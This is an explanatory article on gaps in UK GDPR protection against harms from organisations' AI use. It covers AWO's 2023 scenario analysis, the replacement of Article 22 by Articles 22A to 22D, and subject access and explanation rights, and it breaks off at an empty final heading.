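# Alex Lawrence-Archer on gaps in UK GDPR protection against AI harms

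## The 2023 analysis and how it tests legal protection

Alex Lawrence-Archer is a solicitor at AWO, a London law firm and consultancy that specialises in data rights, the rights people have over information about themselves. In 2023 AWO analysed whether UK law would protect people in practice when an organisation's use of artificial intelligence harms them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body founded by the Nuffield Foundation in 2018, commissioned the work. AWO looked at several areas of law, and the UK GDPR came up in every case it considered. The UK GDPR is the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended.

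Lawrence-Archer came to the subject through business and government. Earlier in his career, he was a litigator at the commercial law firm Linklaters and spent four years in international development. According to his biography in the Social Market Foundation's *Our People*, he then joined Brolly, a London insurance start-up, as chief operating officer in the year before the GDPR took effect. There, he had to make a business that ran on customer data comply with the regulation. He later held the same post at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, where he worked on AI policy and set up a team to study public attitudes to AI.

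At AWO he often acts for individuals against the organisations that hold their data, and the legal directory Chambers notes his reputation for contentious claimant work. According to CPDP's *Alex Lawrence-Archer*, he acted for Tanya O'Carroll when she sued Meta over people's right to refuse direct marketing online, and the two sides settled in early 2025. He also advises organisations, including trade unions and a browser company. This background matters a little when reading the 2023 analysis, because a firm that sues over data misuse knows where claims tend to fail but also has a professional interest in stronger rights. But Legal 500, another directory, lists the data protection regulator among AWO's key clients, so the firm is not simply an opponent of the system it assessed.

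### What the UK GDPR does

The UK GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Processing covers almost any use of that information, including collecting it, storing it, passing it on or running it through a model. Most of the duties fall on the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A bank that scores loan applicants is a controller, and so is an employer that tracks its staff. The UK government's *Public Sector Equality Duty assessment* of a later reform describes the law's basic design as principles that every organisation must follow, specific duties such as reporting data breaches, and rights for individuals.

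Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, such as consent or performing a contract. Companies often rely on a more flexible basis called "legitimate interests", which Lawrence-Archer explained to a House of Commons committee on 10 May 2023 (Hansard, 2023). His example was a home security camera that also films the neighbours' gardens and front windows. The owner has an acceptable purpose, detecting crime, and needs to film to achieve it. The filming can still be unlawful, because the owner must also weigh that interest against the interests of the people filmed, which may be stronger. An employer with a good business reason for using monitoring software would likewise have to weigh that reason against the interests of the people monitored.

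Individuals have rights against a controller. They can object to some uses of their data, ask for corrections, and make a subject access request for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and information on its use. Access tends to come first because, as Lawrence-Archer told the committee, people cannot put a problem right until they can see what has happened to their data. In 2023 the law also contained Article 22, which generally barred significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement; more permissive rules replaced it on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, applies these rights to the different stages of an AI system's life in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*. A person who thinks a controller has broken the rules can complain to the ICO or bring a claim in court.

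The UK GDPR was written to regulate personal data rather than AI, so it applies to an AI system only as far as the system uses such data. It deals mainly with how the controller handled that data. A worker whose rota has become unbearable must therefore either frame the grievance as a complaint about data or find another law that covers it.

### Why AI regulation in the UK depends on it

The UK GDPR matters so much because the UK has no general AI statute. In March 2023, while the EU was working on its AI Act, the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing laws and regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) explains how the scheme would work, including the government's five principles. AI systems should be safe and secure, and people should be able to get suitable information about how the systems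 work. Their use should be fair, and someone should be answerable for it. Anyone harmed by an AI system should be able to contest the outcome and obtain redress.

Each regulator would interpret these principles for its own sector, with the Financial Conduct Authority applying them in finance and the medicines regulator in pharmaceuticals. At first, regulators would not be legally required to take the principles into account, though the government said it would consider a duty to "have regard" to them. New central government teams would monitor risks and support the regulators, but would not regulate AI themselves.

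A plan of this kind works best where a sector already has a strong regulator. The Institute pointed to large areas without one: recruitment and employment, much of education and policing, retail, and the work of central government departments, such as paying benefits. AWO found that the law that applies in those areas before any harm occurs consists of rules that apply across all sectors, chiefly the UK GDPR and the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination. If those two laws do not work in practice, people in these areas have little other legal protection.

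The policy has changed little despite a change of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024 with a promise to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, but had not acted on it when *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the UK's approach, appeared in 2025. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that "AI is already regulated in the UK" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*). There was still no AI Act in May 2026, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths. *Humans in the lead* also notes that automated decisions have to comply with data protection, equality and administrative law. Lloyd's statement accurately describes the existing laws, but AWO had examined the harder question of whether those laws would help a particular person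 who had suffered a particular harm from an AI system.

### Three scenarios and five questions

This section's description of the method is based on the Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2023 report, which reproduces AWO's summary table. The Institute credits the analysis to AWO and names none of the firm's lawyers as authors, so the findings belong to the firm rather than to Lawrence-Archer personally.

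The Institute gave AWO three hypothetical situations in which the use of AI could cause unintended harm. In the first, an employer uses an AI system to manage shifts. The harms range from pay problems to dismissal and worse working conditions, and no single regulator covers them all. In the second, a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice) in a mortgage application. Finance has its own regulator, and customers can take disputes to an ombudsman for free. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions, which administers most state benefits, advises applicants through a chatbot built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4 that developers can adapt to many uses. The chatbot gives advice and does not decide claims, but bad advice could cost an applicant money.

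AWO answered the same five questions for each scenario. An invented example, in which the shift system keeps cutting a warehouse worker's hours, illustrates the purpose of each question.

1. Are there legal requirements that the organisation must consider in advance? For the worker, this means asking what the employer had to check before it switched the system on, and whether any rule would have stopped it.
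2. Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements? An employer may ignore a duty if nobody is likely to look.
3. Could the individual find out about the harm and produce evidence of it? The worker may see only a thinner rota, with no sign that software produced it or of what data the software used.
4. Is there a legal right to redress? Redress can mean compensation, a correction or a fresh decision, and the worker needs a law that recognises this kind of loss.
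5. Is it practical for an individual to enforce that right? A claim that needs a lawyer and a court hearing may cost more than the lost shifts were worth.

The first two questions are about preventing harm, and the last two are about what happens afterwards. Each pair covers both a written rule and its enforcement, because a legal system can do well on one and badly on the other. The third question connects the two pairs, because someone who never learns that an AI system was involved is unlikely to use even an excellent right to compensation. Averaging the answers would therefore be a mistake. Strong redress does not make up for a harm that stays hidden, though effective prevention would make the later questions matter much less.

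AWO analysed three hypothetical cases rather than following real claimants through the courts or counting how often AI systems cause harm. The cases can show that a gap exists, and where, but not how many people it affects. The Institute chose the cases rather than drawing them at random, and they differ in several respects at once. The mortgage case has a specialist regulator, but it also involves a different technology and a different kind of loss from the workplace case, so one cannot attribute every difference between them to the regulator. AWO's answers are short grades in words, with a line or two of reasons, and the wording of the grades changes from question to question. They record a legal judgement about what would probably happen, and another experienced lawyer might grade some of them higher or lower.

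AWO used scenarios again in a 2025 analysis of AI assistants. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes that analysis.

Lawrence-Archer summarised the 2023 findings in a statement in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. He said effective protection takes rules, strong regulators, a legal right to redress and "realistic avenues" for people to enforce it. These conditions match four of AWO's five questions. He left out the other, which is whether people can find out what happened to them. He said the analysis had found "significant gaps", so AI harms "may not be sufficiently prevented or addressed" even as the technology spreads. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further than this fairly careful claim in the policy briefing that accompanied its report, where it said the analysis "shows safeguards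 for AI-assisted decision-making don't properly protect people". The Institute also made the proposals that followed, including a review of the UK GDPR and a pilot of an AI ombudsman.

### The law that AWO had to assume

The Institute asked AWO to assume that the government would carry out the white paper's proposals and that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the 2023 Bill) as then drafted, so AWO did not assess the law exactly as it stood in July 2023. This was reasonable at the time, because Computer Weekly expected the Bill to become law that autumn and an analysis of the older rules might have been out of date within months.

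The assumption mattered because the Bill would have loosened the UK GDPR. Ministers wanted to reduce businesses' compliance costs. The Institute objected that the Bill would widen the grounds for using personal data, remove some of controllers' duties and permit many automated decisions that Article 22 then prohibited. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a briefing for the House of Lords, Jeni Tennison called the Bill the only legislation of that Parliament directly relevant to AI regulation, and argued that parts of it conflicted with the government's white paper.

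Lawrence-Archer had already criticised the Bill in his evidence to MPs, and AWO had helped Reset, a campaign group on digital policy, to prepare its written evidence. He did not present his objections as results of the analysis for the Institute. He objected to a new category of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime. A controller that relied on one would still have to show that its use of data was necessary, but would no longer have to weigh anyone else's interests, so in his camera example the neighbours' objections would not be considered. He also thought that wider grounds for refusing access requests would force many people to fight first for their data and then over whatever it revealed, which he called "a doubling of the process". He accepted that the GDPR places real burdens on businesses of all sizes, but doubted that the Bill's modest savings justified the loss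 of protection, particularly as many firms would still have to comply with EU rules.

The Bill reached its second reading in the Lords on 19 December 2023, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, but it fell before becoming law when the Prime Minister called the 2024 general election. The new government then introduced its own bill. Sir John Whittingdale, the Conservative MP who had taken the earlier bill through its committee and report stages in the Commons, suggested to the Secretary of State that the two were "almost identical" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2025). That somewhat overstates the similarity, because the new government had rejected the earlier plan to change the role of data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance inside an organisation, as Privacy Laws & Business noted. The new bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act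 2025 (the 2025 Act) on 19 June 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK*.

AWO's grades therefore describe a version of the UK GDPR that never came into force, although the 2025 Act later brought in some of the same changes. In its briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that AWO had found people to lack sufficient protection "under existing legislation", but it had told AWO to assume a weaker law than the one then in force. The difference hardly matters for some of the gaps, since a regulator short of money or a claimant who cannot afford a court case is in the same position under either version. It matters more for findings about what a controller must do before it uses an AI system, because these can depend on a clause that Parliament never passed.

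## What the law requires before an AI system is used

AWO first asked whether an organisation must meet any legal requirements before it starts using an AI system. Its answers, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published, were "limited" for the shift system, "medium" for the mortgage tool and "low" for the benefits chatbot.

AWO found that the UK GDPR and the Equality Act place some requirements on the employer using the shift system, but they do not deal with all the harms in the scenario and would not fundamentally prevent the employer from using it. The mortgage lender must also follow the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, and AWO thought that the law might not permit it to use the tool as the scenario described. The advance requirements are weakest for the chatbot, which a government department uses to advise people about money they may depend on. AWO thought that the UK GDPR probably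 does not rule it out, and the extra guidance on AI for public bodies is not binding and nobody monitors whether they follow it.

AWO's grades only partly reflect the law today because AWO assumed that the 2023 Bill had become law. The 2025 Act relaxed the rules on automated decisions in much the same way as the Bill would have. But the Institute also expected the Bill to remove the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of data, and that duty remains. In such an assessment, a controller studies the risks that a planned use poses to people and decides how to reduce them. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a guide to automated decision-making, says controllers must carry out an assessment where their automated decisions are likely to create a high risk.

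This probably makes only a modest difference to AWO's grades. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, defended impact assessments to MPs in May 2023, saying that they make controllers think through the consequences of a system and do not act as a brake on it (Hansard, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, 2023). An employer that has thought carefully about its shift software can usually still use it.

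### Article 22 and the argument over what it meant

Until February 2026, the UK GDPR's main rule on automated decisions was Article 22. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that was based "solely" on automated processing and had a legal or "similarly significant" effect on them. Refusing someone a visa has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application usually doesn't affect a person's legal rights, but it can matter just as much to them.

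A controller could automate a significant decision only if this was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. A controller relying on a contract or consent had to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions applied to special category data, such as health data.

The contract exception worried the TUC (2023), the federation that represents most British unions, because it expected employers to argue routinely that automated processing was necessary for an employment contract. "Necessary" should mean more than convenient. Managers wrote rotas before they had software for it, for example, which suggests that automating the task is not necessary. But an employer could still claim that it was, and leave the worker to dispute the claim.

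Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right for people to invoke. If it was a prohibition, a controller broke the law as soon as it took a significant decision by computer, unless an exception applied. If it was only a right, the controller could carry on until somebody objected, which would have been of little use to a warehouse worker who did not know that software was cutting her hours. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Sinclair both called Article 22 a prohibition. The ICO takes the same view of the old law, since it describes the 2025 reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

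The EU's Court of Justice settled the point for EU law on 7 December 2023, five months after the Institute published AWO's grades. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. UK courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

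### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. If a computer refused someone a loan in January 2026, that person would still rely on the old Article 22.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or their performance at work. As before, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

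Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. A controller may not take a solely automated significant decision that rests even partly on special category data unless it meets one of two conditions:

- The decision is based entirely on processing of personal data to which the person has explicitly consented.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

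Article 22B(4) also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", the category Lawrence-Archer objected to. Outside these restrictions, a controller no longer needs an exception to automate a significant decision, but it still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data.

Article 22C requires safeguards for any significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The article does not require a human to check a decision before it takes effect, so the safeguards mostly help people to correct a bad decision after the system has made it.

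Article 22D gives ministers power to change how the rules work by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. They can also add to the safeguards or declare that a particular measure is not good enough. The regulations cannot amend Article 22C itself, so ministers cannot use them to remove the right to contest a decision. However, a minister could declare that a brief human check counts as meaningful involvement, and the safeguards would then not apply to decisions that had received one.

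The police and the intelligence services work under separate rules, which the 2025 Act also changed. A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently fall outside that rule if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it.

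Much of the UK GDPR's new wording needs interpretation, and the regulator has not finished providing it. The ICO issued draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the older version stays available until the new one is final, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as "forthcoming". Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was also collecting evidence on AI agents for the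 code, including on who counts as their controller. The draft is therefore the best available sign of how the regulator will apply the new articles, but it could change, and a court could disagree with it.

### Harms that these rules miss

Both the old and new rules apply only where a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant and no human is meaningfully involved. An AI system can do a good deal of harm without meeting all three conditions.

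Many systems only advise a human. In one example from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. Because the manager reviews the data, Articles 22A to 22D do not apply to the warning. If the data were wrong and the manager believed them, the employee could still use other data rights, such as the right to have the data corrected, but would not have the four safeguards.

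The ICO's draft sets a fairly high standard for human reviewers. They should have the training to understand the system and the authority to change its output. They should also consider the relevant data for themselves, and must do so for each person before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

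The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* warns that many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising that the tools trigger specific data protection duties. A report by LOTI and Shoosmiths notes that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer before the decision, because they then do not have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions. A conscientious reviewer may leave the person affected better off, but one who nearly always agrees with the software gives the organisation a way to claim that the rules do not apply.

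The SCHUFA ruling deals with part of this problem by treating an influential score as a decision. Under the UK's new wording, controllers must instead consider how much a decision relies on profiling when they judge the human's role in it. The wording does not say that a company which only supplies a score has taken a decision. A British borrower with a complaint about a score could cite SCHUFA, but could not count on a UK court to follow it.

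Small decisions that add up are another difficulty. The legal test is whether "a decision" is significant, but a shift system may make hundreds, each with a minor effect. Losing one shift might not qualify, even if a year of such losses left a worker unable to pay the rent. The ICO's draft helps somewhat by treating a system that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift, using predictions of productivity, as making significant decisions. It also advises controllers to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect. But the factory example concerns pay, and an unpredictable rota that makes childcare hard to arrange is less clearly covered. AWO found that the law was weakest on general working conditions of this kind.

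The benefits chatbot has a more basic problem, because it advises applicants and does not decide their claims. If it wrongly tells a woman that she cannot claim a benefit, and she never applies, the Department for Work and Pensions has not refused her anything. She might argue that the answer was itself a decision, since the ICO's draft defines "decision" broadly enough to include a conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence "actions taken". That argument would be more plausible if the chatbot had assessed her circumstances than if it had misdescribed the benefit in general terms. The draft does not discuss a case like hers, and AWO's low grade seems about right under the new articles too.

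Software that applies simple rules can also fall outside the law on automated decision-making. The ICO does not regard a system as making its own decision when it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An employer could write a harsh rule and have software apply it to thousands of people. Whether that counted as automated decision-making would depend on how much evaluation the software did, which is a poor guide to the harm to the people affected.

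### The mortgage application under the old and new rules

Suppose a lender's software analyses a recording of an applicant's voice and refuses the mortgage without human review. The refusal is a significant decision under both versions of the law, but the requirements the lender must meet to make it lawfully have changed. Those requirements depend on what the software does with the voice.

| What the software does | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
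|---|---|---|
| Predicts reliability, without identifying the applicant or inferring a sensitive trait | The lender needed an exception: contract, legal authority or explicit consent | The lender needs no exception but must provide the four safeguards |
| Uses the voice to identify the applicant, or infers a sensitive trait such as ill health | The lender needed an exception, and also explicit consent or a substantial public interest | The lender needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest |

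The restrictions on special category data have changed little, so the legal limits on the software depend on whether it uses such data. A voice or a face does not automatically qualify. ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) explains that biometric data are special category data only where a controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. A lender does this when it matches an applicant's voice to a stored voiceprint, but not when it already knows who is speaking and listens for hesitation as a sign of unreliability.

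Inferences can still bring the software under the stricter rule. The ICO considers the lender to be processing special category data if it intends to infer something about health or ethnicity, or to treat people differently because of such an inference, even if the inference is wrong. But software could learn to give worse scores to people whose speech is affected by a stroke without the lender intending to infer anything about health. On the ICO's test, that might not be special category processing. The Equality Act could still apply, since it covers some policies that unintentionally disadvantage disabled people, but the applicant would have to know about the pattern and prove it.

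So a tool that looks unusually intrusive may fall under the looser regime. Under the old Article 22, a lender would have struggled to show that analysing voices was necessary for a mortgage contract, because it could assess affordability from income, debts and repayment history. It would probably have needed explicit consent. Under the new articles, it needs neither contractual necessity nor explicit consent, provided that the software makes no sensitive inference and the lender offers the safeguards. It still needs a lawful basis. If it chose legitimate interests, it would have to show that the analysis was necessary for its purpose and weigh its own interests against the applicant's. The tool might fail those tests and therefore be unlawful.

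If the software does use special category data, the lender would most likely rely on explicit consent, which has demanding conditions. The ICO says that explicit consent must be freely given, informed and possible to withdraw. The lender would have to ask for it separately from other consents, and explain the logic of the decision and its likely consequences. An applicant who could not get a mortgage without agreeing might argue that their consent was not freely given. Article 22B also requires the decision to be based "entirely" on data whose processing the person has explicitly consented to, which would seem to include income and credit history as well as the voice recording. The alternative route requires a substantial public interest, which is hard to show for ordinary lending. It is easier to show for fraud detection, and the ICO's example is a financial firm with a legal duty to detect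 crime.

### Recognised legitimate interests

One of Lawrence-Archer's main concerns in his evidence to MPs on the 2023 Bill was recognised legitimate interests, the new lawful basis that needs no balancing exercise. He called it "quite a radical departure" because balancing was fundamental to the existing law. Hansard records that he was relaxed about a neighbouring clause, which only listed examples of ordinary legitimate interests. He did not discuss Article 22 in that evidence.

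He was particularly concerned about who could use it. The list included preventing crime, a purpose that a neighbour or a corner shop could rely on as well as the police. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, asked whether the owner of the home camera in his example would no longer need to consider if filming the neighbours was disproportionate to the risk, and Lawrence-Archer agreed.

The 2025 Act created this lawful basis, but Article 22B(4) bars organisations from relying on it, even partly, for significant decisions made by software alone. The ICO gives the automatic freezing of a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. A bank could not rely on a recognised interest in preventing crime for such a freeze, and would need another lawful basis, such as a legal obligation or ordinary legitimate interests. This limit answers Lawrence-Archer's objection for one important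 group of AI uses. It does not help the neighbours, because recording their gardens involves no decision about them. It also does not help where software flags a customer as a suspected thief and a security guard makes a real decision about what to do next.

### Whether safeguards can replace a ban

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government calling the new rules a "more permissive framework". There are better arguments for allowing automation than reducing the cost of compliance, on which the government largely based its earlier case for reform. The ICO's draft guidance says that automated decisions can be quicker, and that organisations can apply consistent criteria which they can audit and improve, whereas human decision-makers vary. Automation also helps small firms to grow. These articles now give a person refused credit by software the right to a second opinion, but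 not a person refused by a loan officer, even if the officer's mood affected the decision. The change is also smaller than "permissive" suggests, since a controller must still have a lawful basis, treat people fairly and assess serious risks in advance.

Critics replied that safeguards wrongly leave the work to the person affected by the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute said a right to contest decisions gives less protection in practice than a prohibition. Laura Irvine of the Law Society of Scotland told MPs that the Bill would make automation almost the default, "with safeguards as an add-on". Sinclair pointed to Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system wrongly told people they had been overpaid benefits. She said it made more than 500,000 incorrect decisions, and that Australians were asking whether a rule like Article 22 would have prevented them.

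Article 22 might not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, because it allowed automated decisions that the law authorised, and a government department would probably have claimed such authority, rightly or wrongly. Robodebt is better evidence for the critics' more general point about scale. A system can make the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, and a right to contest corrects it one person at a time, for those who have the confidence and time to complain. Article 22's prohibition also needed somebody to enforce it, but it at least required the organisation to justify automating a decision before anyone was harmed. Articles 22A to 22D removed that requirement for most decisions that do not use special category data.

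## Finding out what an AI system did and proving harm

AWO's third question was whether the person harmed could find out about the harm and produce evidence of it. AWO's answers, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published, were "low/medium" for the worker and "poor" for both the mortgage applicant and the benefits claimant.

The worker does slightly better because of employment law. The Employment Rights Act entitles her to an itemised payslip, which must show her hours if her pay depends on them. By comparing two payslips, she could prove how much work she had lost, but not that software had cut her hours or why. The mortgage applicant knows that the lender refused her, but AWO thought she would find it especially difficult to identify the harm, because the tool is opaque and her data rights would not reveal enough about how it works. The benefits claimant may not suspect a problem, since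 wrong advice from a chatbot looks much like right advice. AWO pointed out that she would depend on guidance that does not bind the Department for Work and Pensions, and on the UK GDPR, which does not require an explanation when the system produces its answer.

The reasons AWO gave for these three grades do not depend on the 2023 Bill, so they still largely hold.

### What a person can ask for

A controller must give people a privacy notice, whether or not they ask for one, covering what it uses their data for and who else receives the data. According to Reset's written evidence to MPs, controllers often list all their purposes and all their data without showing which data serve which purpose. Reset gave the example of a food delivery company that tracks its workers minute by minute, mainly to manage their performance. The company might occasionally use the same data to catch someone lying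 about a delay at a restaurant. If the notice doesn't separate the two purposes, the company can present all of the tracking as crime prevention, which is harder to challenge.

A subject access request gives a person a copy of the data held about them. The warehouse worker could ask for her shift records, productivity figures and any score the system had given her, and could also ask where the data came from and who received them. She would not normally get the software or her colleagues' data. This is a serious limit if she suspects discrimination, because she would need to show that the system treats one group of workers worse than another, and she cannot do that with only her own data.

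She can also ask how some automated decisions work. Article 15(1)(h) of the UK GDPR requires a controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that are solely automated, and to explain their likely consequences. Privacy notices must include this information too. The duty does not clearly cover decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved. If a manager reviews the software's warning about an employee's lateness before disciplining him, the employee can ask for the underlying data but has no clear right to know how the software produced the warning.

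### Explaining one particular decision

Lawyers have long disagreed about what "the logic involved" means. On a narrow reading, a lender could describe its software in general terms, perhaps by saying that it considers income, credit history and features of the applicant's voice. On a broader reading, the lender would have to explain why it refused this applicant. The article itself does not mention an explanation of the decision reached, but one of the law's recitals does. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help with interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

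The EU's Court of Justice adopted something close to the broader reading on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment suggested she could not afford it. The court held she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

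An explanation of this kind could help the mortgage applicant. If she learned that a slightly higher income would have changed the result, she could check whether the lender had recorded her income correctly. If she learned that only a different voice would have changed it, she would have some evidence for a discrimination claim. The explanation may still be incomplete, because software trained on thousands of recordings does not necessarily follow a rule that anyone at the lender can describe.

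Like the SCHUFA ruling, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind UK courts. But the UK provision comes from the same EU text, so a judge could adopt the ruling's reasoning fairly easily. An applicant whose lender had bought a score from another company would have to persuade the judge to follow SCHUFA as well.

Article 22C may close part of the gap. It requires organisations to give people information about a decision, which is closer to an explanation of that decision than "the logic involved" is, but it does not mention reasons. A lender could argue that it had complied by telling the applicant that software had refused her. That reading seems too narrow, because the article also gives her a right to contest the refusal, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it. The EU court relied on a similar argument in Dun & Bradstreet. But this argument does not help the employee whose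 manager reviewed the software's warning, because Article 22C does not cover his case.

### How long an access request takes

Even a person who is entitled to information may wait a long time for it. At the committee hearing in May 2023, Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, asked Lawrence-Archer how long people took on average to resolve basic breaches of their data rights. According to Hansard, he would not give an average but said that some controllers hand over data quickly while others argue about it at length, and that the ICO expected people to complain to the controller first. As a practitioner, he estimated that the whole process could take "anything up to, say, 10 to 12 months" in slower cases.

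He expected the 2023 Bill to make the wait much longer, because many people would first have to fight for access, perhaps in court. According to Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, AWO had already estimated in a September 2022 paper, updated in March 2023, that resolving a basic breach could take up to 20 months.

Darren Jones, another Labour MP, explained how a complaint could take that long in Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2023). He did not attribute the calculation to AWO, but he reached the same figure:

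1. The company takes up to two months over the access request.
2. It takes up to another two months to say whether it accepts a complaint about access.
3. If it does not, the Information Commissioner takes up to six months to decide whether it should have.
4. The company then has one month to provide the data, by which time 11 months have passed.
5. The person reads the data and complains to the company about what it did with them. If the company does not deal with the complaint, the person can go to the Commissioner in month 14 at the earliest.
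6. The Commissioner takes up to six months to resolve this second complaint, which brings the total to 20.

The calculation assumes that the company refuses access and that everyone takes as long as the rules allow. Twenty months is a reasonable estimate of a bad case under the Bill. The calculation doesn't show how common such cases would have been, but Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2024) predicted in *The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that "many standard complaints" would take 20 months or longer. Ravi Naik is a colleague of Lawrence-Archer's at AWO, and they wrote the briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Their point about the effect of such delays is more convincing. An employee who asks how her employer monitors her may have left the job before she gets an answer.

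### Which of the changes became law

Most of the extra delay would have come from a new test for refusing requests. The UK GDPR lets a controller refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The 2023 Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive" and required controllers to consider factors such as the nature of the request and their relationship with the person making it.

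Reset pointed out that it was unclear how these factors would count. An employee has a close relationship with her employer, while most people have none with the data brokers that trade in their information, and either fact might make a request look more or less vexatious. The word "vexatious" was already used in freedom of information law, where courts had asked whether a request had a reasonable foundation in its value to the requester or the public. Reset therefore feared that controllers would start asking people why they wanted their own data. The Bill put the burden of justifying a refusal on the controller but did not require it to give the person reasons, so she might have had to challenge a refusal she did not understand.

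Lawrence-Archer told MPs that a company might prefer not to hand over the data and sincerely believe that it did not have to. He was concerned that the Bill gave such a company many more arguments for refusing, which ordinary people would then have to answer against its lawyers. The government wanted to make it easier for organisations to refuse troublesome requests, and some requests are a burden. But Reset noted that both examples in the government's consultation response seemed to describe requests that controllers could already refuse.

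The government that took office in 2024 left this change out of its own bill. In *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025), the campaign group Open Rights Group welcomed the removal of the "vexatious" test and of a requirement to contact an organisation before complaining formally to the regulator. The ICO already expected people to contact the organisation first in 2023, so dropping the requirement may not have saved them much time.

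Lawrence-Archer and Naik objected to a late amendment that limited how hard a controller must look for a person's data, because it might let organisations plead that their own systems were too complex to search. The 2025 Act did limit searches, entitling people only to what a "reasonable and proportionate" search can find. This probably changed less than the two lawyers feared, because UK courts had already limited searches in much the same way. It could still matter for AI systems, which may spread a person's data across logs, scores and a supplier's servers.

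A controller still normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. The 2025 Act lets it pause the time limit while it waits for clarification it reasonably needs. However, since June 2026 controllers have had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay, with no fixed deadline for resolving it.

The 20-month estimate was for a process that Parliament never enacted. Lawrence-Archer's figure of 10 to 12 months is a better estimate of how long a slow complaint takes today, although he gave it before the new rules existed.

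### Cases where access rights worked

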